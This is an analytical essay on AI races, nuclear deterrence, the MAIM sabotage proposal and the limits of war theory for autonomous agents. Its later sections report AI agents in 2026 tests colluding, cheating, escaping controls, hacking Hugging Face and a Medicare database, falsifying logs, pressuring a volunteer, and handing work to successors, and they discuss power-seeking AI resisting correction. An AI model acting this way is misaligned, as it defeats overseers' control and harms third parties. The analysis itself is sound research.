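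In September 2026 the sides in the United States were reversed. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman wanted a slower pace, and Donald Trump refused. Anyone who models the United States as a single player has to choose whose preferences to use, and that choice may determine which game the model describes. It also affects how the model treats the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Citizens would see it as a harm, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as one of the benefits of winning.

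The payoffs are just as uncertain. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but note that the second country might gain more by learning from the first's work. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, but the loser might still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. In that case, a state could reduce the danger by stopping its own programme even after losing, which makes restraint more attractive than their model suggests.

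A leading state might even prefer a race to a mutual pause, in which case there is no dilemma for it to escape. Game theorists call it deadlock when both sides prefer this. Suppose nobody building superintelligence is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and the leader would win 80% of races. Without any risk of catastrophe, it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from a race. If it put the risk at 1%, it would still prefer racing unless catastrophe was about 59 times as bad as winning was good:

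$$0.99 \times 0.6 > 0.01D, \quad \text{so} \quad D < 59.4$$

This may be closer to Trump's view than a prisoner's dilemma is. He believes the United States is ahead and sees little need for new safety rules. Even a completely reliable assurance that China would hold back would not persuade a president who thought this way to pause.

### Leaders who doubt the danger

The most serious objection to the hopeful models is that leaders act on the risk they perceive, whatever the real risk may be. In the worked example, a leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 15% would race against a pausing rival unless *C* was above 43:

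$$0.9 \times (0.99 - 0.01C) > 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad C < 43$$

One such leader is enough to start a race. Suppose both governments put *C* at 5, but one thinks the risk is 15% and the other thinks it is 1%. The government that sees a 1% risk races whatever its rival does. The other knows this, and at *C* = 5 its best reply to a racing rival is to race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk as well as trust.

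Doubt about superintelligence can also make leaders less likely to race. A leader who dismisses it as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many to do, has no reason to race for the decisive advantage it might bring. The dangerous case is a leader who believes in that advantage but dismisses the risk. Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins suggests he believes winning would bring some advantage, though he may have meant chips and exports rather than superintelligence.

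Roussel and colleagues reply that perceptions are changing. They point to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the extinction warning signed two months later by leading researchers and AI executives, and the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November. Governments then set up AI safety institutes and agreed to link them in an international network. On this view, the perceived *C* is rising, and a pause could come to serve each state's interests even if the real danger stays the same.

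The reply is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government, and no government has given up a lead to reduce the risk. Trump has since cancelled Biden's reporting rules and removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. The events of 2026 are more encouraging. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six American companies accepted voluntary controls, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, though neither government has agreed to pause.

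## Can deterrence hold between AI powers?

Nuclear deterrence will probably hold despite advanced AI, because a country needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate disastrously against an attacker. Some writers want a similar arrangement for AI, in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's attempts at superintelligence. That looks much less reliable, mainly because nobody can be sure when such an attempt has begun.

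### The power to strike back

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that makes it not worth taking. A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive the worst first strike its enemy could manage. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and when two rivals both have it, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither side can then gain by attacking first, and a government that trusts its weapons to survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

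James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect weak states in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country could not have held out alone against a determined great power, but now nobody can safely invade North Korea. That would still be true if AI made the United States or China several times richer.

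Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with weaker forces. Deterrence therefore protects a country's survival much better than it protects distant territory. A lead in military AI could still help a state seize or defend places that matter less to its rival.

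### How AI might weaken it

Missile submarines survive because the sea is large and noisy, but software that combined faint signals from many sensors might find them. Similar software could follow missile-carrying trucks in satellite images. Better tracking could help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys, and a cyberattack could cut leaders off from their forces. After holding workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security, RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance relies on several conditions that may not hold.

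These abilities would be most dangerous in combination. Suppose a country has 100 warheads on separate launchers. A first strike destroys each with 95% probability, and a missile shield stops 90% of those that get away. Each warhead then has a chance of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of reaching its target, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%$$

To bring that below 1%, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance to about one in 10,000.

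The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. An attack that disabled the whole command system would break that assumption, which makes it the most worrying possibility. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* acknowledges that superintelligence might produce a weapon capable of this.

### Fearon's case for countermeasures

According to Fearon, the threatened country would have many ways to respond. It could separate its command system more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. If the attacker disabled the command system with a cyberattack, it would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the effects wore off. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the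 reach of enemy ships.

Missile shields have similar problems. A missile that changes course at random is very hard to intercept, cheap decoys multiply the targets, and nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

The attacker also could not rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together the first time, and Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for such a strike.

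Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers. He offers no countermeasure, but he doubts nuclear weapons would be among anyone's top five problems by then.

### Is that enough?

The weak point in Fearon's argument is that countermeasures take time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the leader's main advantage would be how fast it could develop and field new weapons, more than any particular weapon. If it found a new way to track submarines every year, a rival that needed five years to adapt could not keep up. Fearon replies that the leader also has to build factories, train people and settle thousands of practical details. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI would speed up production as much as invention. Even if it did, decoys and printed codes are much easier to produce than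 a missile shield.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out by reasoning what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that people who speculate about it may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't help a government choose a policy. As Fearon says, if we can imagine any power that physics allows, there is no way to protect against every possible threat.

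Karl Mueller of RAND points out, in the same volume as Fearon, that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first. Less drastic reactions could be dangerous too. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, countries have less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear operations when they are confident they could strike back. A country that lost this confidence might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

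Reassurance is also harder than it was in the Cold War, because three countries now need it. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, says that China's rise as a third major nuclear power has made the old balance between Washington and Moscow less stable. If China builds more missiles to guard against American AI, the United States may decide it needs more to deter China and Russia together, and Russia may then respond.

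A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that the danger is grave whoever wins if AGI undermines it. This weakens the case for racing in either case, although a government that expected deterrence to fail would still rather have the advantage than face a rival that had it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

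*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to AI development itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

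The clearest trigger in their proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Ordinary use of AI by human researchers would not count. A worried state would begin with spying and covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

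Several measures are meant to prevent escalation. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would avoid sudden, drastic efforts to shield their projects, and would eventually let each other inspect those projects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote more cautiously that they expected it to "become the default regime". The second claim is easier to defend. Washington and Beijing probably could damage each other's data centres, but that does not yet amount to deterrence, because a threat deters only those who know about it and neither government is known to have threatened to sabotage the other's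 AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | Outsiders can see data centres but not most advances in software |
| The line | A nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook | No agreed line; the proposed one is fully automated AI research |
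| Certainty of effect | A few warheads would cause enormous damage | Sabotage could fail or only cause a delay |
| Cost of a false alarm | Possibly nuclear war, but a secure state can afford to wait | Anything from a damaged project to war, and waiting may mean acting too late |

The last row shows the most important difference. In nuclear deterrence, secure weapons give a government time to check a warning, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, so the pressure to act on a doubtful warning grows the longer the government waits.

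In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear line and a way to tell who is responsible for an attack, and that the other three are doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the threat is to stop a project before it is finished, and sabotage can do that whether or not the victim knows who did it. That is correct for a single act of sabotage, but they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The rival can hardly heed that warning if it doesn't know who sent it or mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault.

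### Seeing an attempt in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot watch each other closely enough for MAIM to work. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave no trace outside the laboratory. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites, while their owners tried to mislead them. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent monitoring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets.

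A state could therefore miss a real attempt or sabotage a harmless project. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a dash to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence, because real attempts would be rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance of one in any given year. The watching state would detect it 90% of the time, but it also gets a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. If an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

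$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

so nearly three alarms in four would be false. The numbers are only illustrative, but a government that sabotaged a rival at every alarm would usually be attacking something harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because MAIM depends on states knowing when to act. Their other answer is better. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to collect more evidence, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. If the process took only days or weeks, as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested it might, there would be no time for more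 evidence or inspections.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, sees the long, uncertain period before AGI as the main danger and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. The openness would help MAIM, but the added speed would leave governments less time to check whether an alarm is real.

### A trigger that nobody has agreed

Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The proposed trigger does not fully solve this. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. If AI does half the research one year and nine-tenths a few years later, there is no abrupt change when the last human stops making decisions. A company could also keep a few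 people in the process to avoid setting off the trigger.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also restrain people.

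This answers the claim that MAIM needs an exact threshold. It is less convincing about this particular threshold, because automated research takes place inside a company's computers and would be harder to notice than a national blackout. Courts decide what "reasonable" means, but the United States and China have no judge whom both would obey. Regular talks could narrow the disagreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, but the two governments would first have to admit that they might attack each other's companies.

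### What if sabotage only causes a delay?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a deeper problem in their commentary on MAIM. If the penalty for racing is the loss of the project, a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one that is caught.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose success is worth 1 more to a state than stopping, sabotage works with probability *s*, and being sabotaged costs the state an extra *P* on top of the lost project. The state keeps racing if

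$$(1 - s) > sP$$

With *P* at zero, the state races even if sabotage works 99% of the time, because it loses nothing more if sabotaged. If *s* is 0.9, an extra penalty of just over 0.11 is enough to stop it, but if *s* is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 1, the value of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the racing state would have to divert money and engineers to protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would feel justified in doing more. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, as long as it holds off a destabilising attempt for some years, until states can agree on something more dependable.

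That answer is reasonable, but it supports only a smaller claim, that delay is valuable when leads are short. If the United States is about seven months ahead, sabotage that delayed it by seven months would leave China and the United States equally close to superintelligence. But the Americans would then have both a motive and an excuse to sabotage China's projects in return.

Past attacks on weapons programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. If an attack destroyed a company's data centre, its work might similarly resume as a secret government project, which would be harder to monitor.

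### Could the threat cause a war?

China might have to risk nuclear war to carry out a MAIM threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If Americans expected them to make that choice, they would not believe the threat. If the Americans were wrong, the two countries could end up in a war that neither wanted.

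Arnold describes a worse possibility, a version of the logic of preventive war. Each side fears that if it seems close to superintelligence, the other will attack, so each has reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence would create these pressures anyway, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. The first argument is partly right. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might consider an attack whether or not anyone had named the policy. But many leaders do not expect this, and a public doctrine of sabotage could persuade them to treat ordinary research as a threat. A state might use the second argument to justify sabotage, but its victim would be unlikely to agree.

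Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China's own nuclear programme is a closer case. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking it before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to, even though China could not yet have struck the United States.

### Dispersed and copied systems

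A state can disable a rival's data centres only if it can find and reach them. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide data centres, put them underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. The supply of chips is also fragile, and protecting both the buildings and the supply would take years, during which the developer would fall behind its competitors.

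That answer is convincing at present for the largest training runs. It weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on inspection methods that do not yet exist to deal with this. It also applies poorly to finished models. Someone can copy a model's parameters in hours, and destroying the data centre where it was trained would not destroy the copies. A state would therefore have to carry out sabotage before the dangerous system existed, when evidence of the danger was weakest.

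Stealing a rival's AI model can also make sabotage less necessary, because a country that can copy the model has less reason to fear falling behind. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. But theft also gives another government a system it may not be able to control.

### Protecting AI instead of leaving it exposed

MAIM requires each state to leave its most important AI projects open to attack. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Weak protection for AI also carries a risk that weak missile defence did not, because it helps criminals and spies steal the models.

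Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have since worked on alternatives that rely more on protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it and American progress could continue. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches use the idea from nuclear strategy that a state does not have to panic if it can survive an attack.

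Resilience would make false alarms less dangerous, since a state that could recover from being second would have less reason to attack on doubtful evidence. But a well-protected project is also harder to stop if its owner is trying to dominate everyone else or has lost control of what it built, which is the problem MAIM was designed to avoid. This drawback matters less if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that comes second, because that country would not need to attack its rival's data centres.

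## Where do theories made for human actors fail?

Theories of war and deterrence fail most clearly for AI where they assume that somebody ordered an attack. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and for days the victim did not know whose agents they were. That is one of four assumptions the theories make about weapons and the people who use them:

- Weapons do not act unless someone orders them to.
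- Governments can count power, at least roughly.
- An attack has an author with a motive.
- People make the decisions, at human speed and afraid of dying.

All four were already doubtful for human beings, but AI strains some of them much more than others.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face breach grew out of a very difficult hacking test that OpenAI had assigned to tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and helped each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, which Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, describes as an offshoot of that cheating. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They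 also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The evidence for this incident is unusually good, because the victim, the developer and outsiders all published accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The outside team, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had only six days to reconstruct what happened.

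Less is public about a case in Australia. HuffPost Greece reported in October 2026 that, during another internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent broke into a database of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. It called this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. That can only mean the first without a human attacker, since hackers had already used agents against governments.

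Britain's AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% of runs with unauthorised actions does not show how often ordinary products misbehave.

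Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. On 16 October three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named the most serious cases "control incidents". In these, a highly capable agent significantly exceeds the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to by its operator or an adversary.

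Most of the well-documented cases come from tests with reduced safeguards, but they are still relevant to war. A military cyber unit would also have to remove many safeguards, because a model that refused to attack anyone would be useless to it. An article in Just Security, an American journal on security law, warns that losing control of agents during a government cyber operation could cause far more harm than the Hugging Face breach and could lead to escalation.

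### Who did it, and why?

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly connected the attack to its own tests. The day before, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still discussed the attack alongside the tools that state hackers and criminals were starting to build.

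That same month a real attacker, with suspected links to China, used agents against Taiwan's government, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). The two events had a good deal in common:

| | Hugging Face | Taiwan's government |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators found | More than 17,000 recorded events, stolen credentials, access to internal data | Twelve waves of attacks, 85 compromised accounts, over 2,500 stolen personnel files |
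| Who chose the target | The agents | Presumably people |
| Public explanation | A test that went wrong, five days after the announcement | None from Taipei, which confirmed the attack in mid-August without naming a culprit |

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators in Beijing would have found falsified logs and an American model run by a company with Pentagon contracts. Washington would have called the break-in an accident, but it would say the same about a spying operation.

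A little probability shows why more evidence might not settle the matter. An investigator should revise the odds of a state attack like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{state attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{accident})}$$

If an accident would leave the same traces as a state attack, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A government that thought a state attack nine times as likely as an accident before the investigation would still think so afterwards. Two governments could examine the same logs and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them trusted its rival.

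Some of the old clues to an attacker's identity are also becoming less reliable. A large, patient campaign used to suggest a state with money and trained staff. In autumn 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in computing costs, an independent researcher told Reuters. The hacker combined China's DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the models' countries of origin would not have identified the user either. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, expects more false-flag attacks, in which one attacker imitates another (IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*). His reasoning is sound, though security companies profit from such warnings.

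AI helps investigators too. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Motive is an even harder problem than identity. OpenAI had trained the main model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and there is no evidence of a grievance or a political aim. A government normally chooses its response based on what the attacker wanted. It might threaten a state that wanted territory and reassure one that was afraid, but neither threats nor reassurance would have any effect on these agents.

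A state can still threaten the owner of an autonomous system. Werner argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that a company that builds such a system, tests it with fewer restrictions and fails to contain it is responsible for the result. Part of deterrence theory therefore still applies, since companies and governments can learn to be more careful if they are punished for carelessness. But the victim has to identify the right company first. And under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them, though an angry government might ignore that distinction.

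US officials wrongly suspected Iraq when someone broke into Pentagon computers in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The United States did not retaliate before it found this out, so uncertainty can make a government wait. In a scenario from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, however, officials disagree about whether to retaliate after an AI-run intrusion takes their country's defence data, and the uncertainty makes escalation more likely. The danger would be greater under MAIM because governments would be expecting sabotage.

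### Power that its owner cannot direct

A rival's AI capability has always been hard to measure, and agents add a different difficulty because a government also needs to know how much of that capability the rival can direct. Axios says in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. An estimate of American power based on what OpenAI's models can break into would be too high if OpenAI cannot choose the targets.

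Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with a promise to hold back when the other side gives in. A state that cannot reliably stop its agents cannot make that promise, so poor control makes it more dangerous without giving it more influence.

### Speed and the fear of death

Leaders who approve only the general plan of a very fast operation may not know what they have started. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an attack that spread through its systems over a weekend, an average of about one every ten seconds over two days. By comparison, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers needed 43 hours of recorded meetings to decide what to do about a few dozen missiles.

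Survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that backing a nuclear threat with an automated system may also make it more credible, because a human has less chance to back down. A government therefore has a reason to give up some control in a crisis, when it most needs to be able to change its mind.

Fear of death matters because deterrence usually depends on threatening something the other side cannot bear to lose. Axios reports that in the July incident, one agent running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor with more. Threatening to shut down such an agent would be pointless if another copy could carry on. But people also sometimes accept death for a cause, and states deter them by threatening other things they value. As long as people make the final decision to go to war, their fear still matters. The more immediate question is what advice AI will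 give them.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors ran one of the first large experiments. They let five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, and built up arms against each other. The models seldom used nuclear weapons, and the worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five models are now several generations old.

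A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed greatly when the scenario changed.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, so it appeared 14 times:

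| | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale places a threat to destroy the enemy's homeland above a limited nuclear strike. A model that went straight to the threat would count as having reached the tactical level without using a nuclear weapon. The differences between models are also less reliable than they look because the counts are small: 86% is 12 appearances and 64% is nine.

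In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats usually failed, and the opponent reduced its own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed of the change. This happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when an accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war itself.

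GPT-5.2 changed most when it had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game and seldom escalated past the tactical level, but with a deadline it won 75% of games and escalated past that level every time. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it very cautious.

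Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it has seemed so far, as there are only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons to judge by.

None of this shows how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne told the models what kind of leader they were playing, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The games had winners but put no real lives at risk, and no humans played them for comparison. As Rendall and colleagues note, models can also often tell when they are being tested, and they may not treat a war game as a real crisis.

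Researchers have since extended the work. Payne's simulations were all in English, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the language of the question can make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. The broader coverage matters because a game about winning a crisis gives a model few chances to show that it can negotiate.

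The experiments are most useful as evidence of how unstable a model's advice can be. A general who asks a model the same question with and without a deadline may get very different answers. Even a government that would never let a model give orders therefore has good reason not to rely on a single one in a crisis.

### A loss that all sides share

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race, unlike any earlier arms race, could cause humanity to lose control to systems more intelligent than people. Developers reward a model for behaviour they like, but many different goals could produce that behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour later. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal might therefore seek power and resist correction, even if it were neither hostile nor conscious.

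This could produce a security dilemma between people and AI. People would fear that the system was about to gain an advantage over them, and the system would act on the likelihood of being shut down, so each would have reason to act first. A race makes the problem worse, because the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

In an ordinary arms race, a rival's failure is good news. If a Soviet missile blew up on its launch pad, the United States was safer. If China lost control of a superintelligence, the United States might be destroyed along with it. Suppose ten developers, in any number of countries, each had an independent 2% chance of losing control. The chance that at least one of them did would be

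$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If an American developer cut its own risk to zero, the total risk would fall only to about 17%. Strategic theories are usually about who wins, but this risk depends much more on how everyone competes.

Biological weapons are a partial precedent. Germs do not plan around the people trying to contain them, as an advanced AI might, but they too can escape and spread across borders. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

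How likely this is remains very uncertain. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incidents of 2026 support part of the argument, because OpenAI's agents got around their controls and tried to conceal what they had done. But they did so to beat a test, and their developer could still stop them, so they were far from being a system that nobody can switch off.

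### Do older theories already cover this?

Principal-agent theory deals with someone (the principal) who delegates work to someone else (the agent) with different aims and better information. Armies have long had this problem. In 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and began an invasion without permission from Tokyo. In 1962 Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. On this view, AI agents are a new kind of disobedient subordinate, and principals can still use the old remedies of choosing agents carefully, watching them, and rewarding or punishing them.

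The comparison with military officers is useful. Choosing an agent carefully may even be easier with AI, because a developer can put a model through the same crisis a thousand times, which nobody can do with a general. Watching is harder, because 1,200 agents can exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in a week. The comparison is weakest on punishment. An officer fears a court martial, but a developer can only retrain a model, and training that rewarded persistence is probably part of what went wrong in July.

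Accident theory looks for the causes of failure in the system rather than in a disobedient individual. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. Scott Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, a guard in Minnesota fired at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, during the Cuban missile crisis. The alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters.

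The Hugging Face breach fits this theory well. Thousands of agents shared the same infrastructure, several safeguards were off, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Accident theory also suggests studying near misses to prevent disasters. METR wants independent investigators to do that for AI, and the planned US-China incident channel could serve a similar purpose. But AI systems, unlike the power stations Perrow studied, can look for ways around their safeguards and alter the records afterwards, so investigators have to allow for evidence tampering by the system itself.

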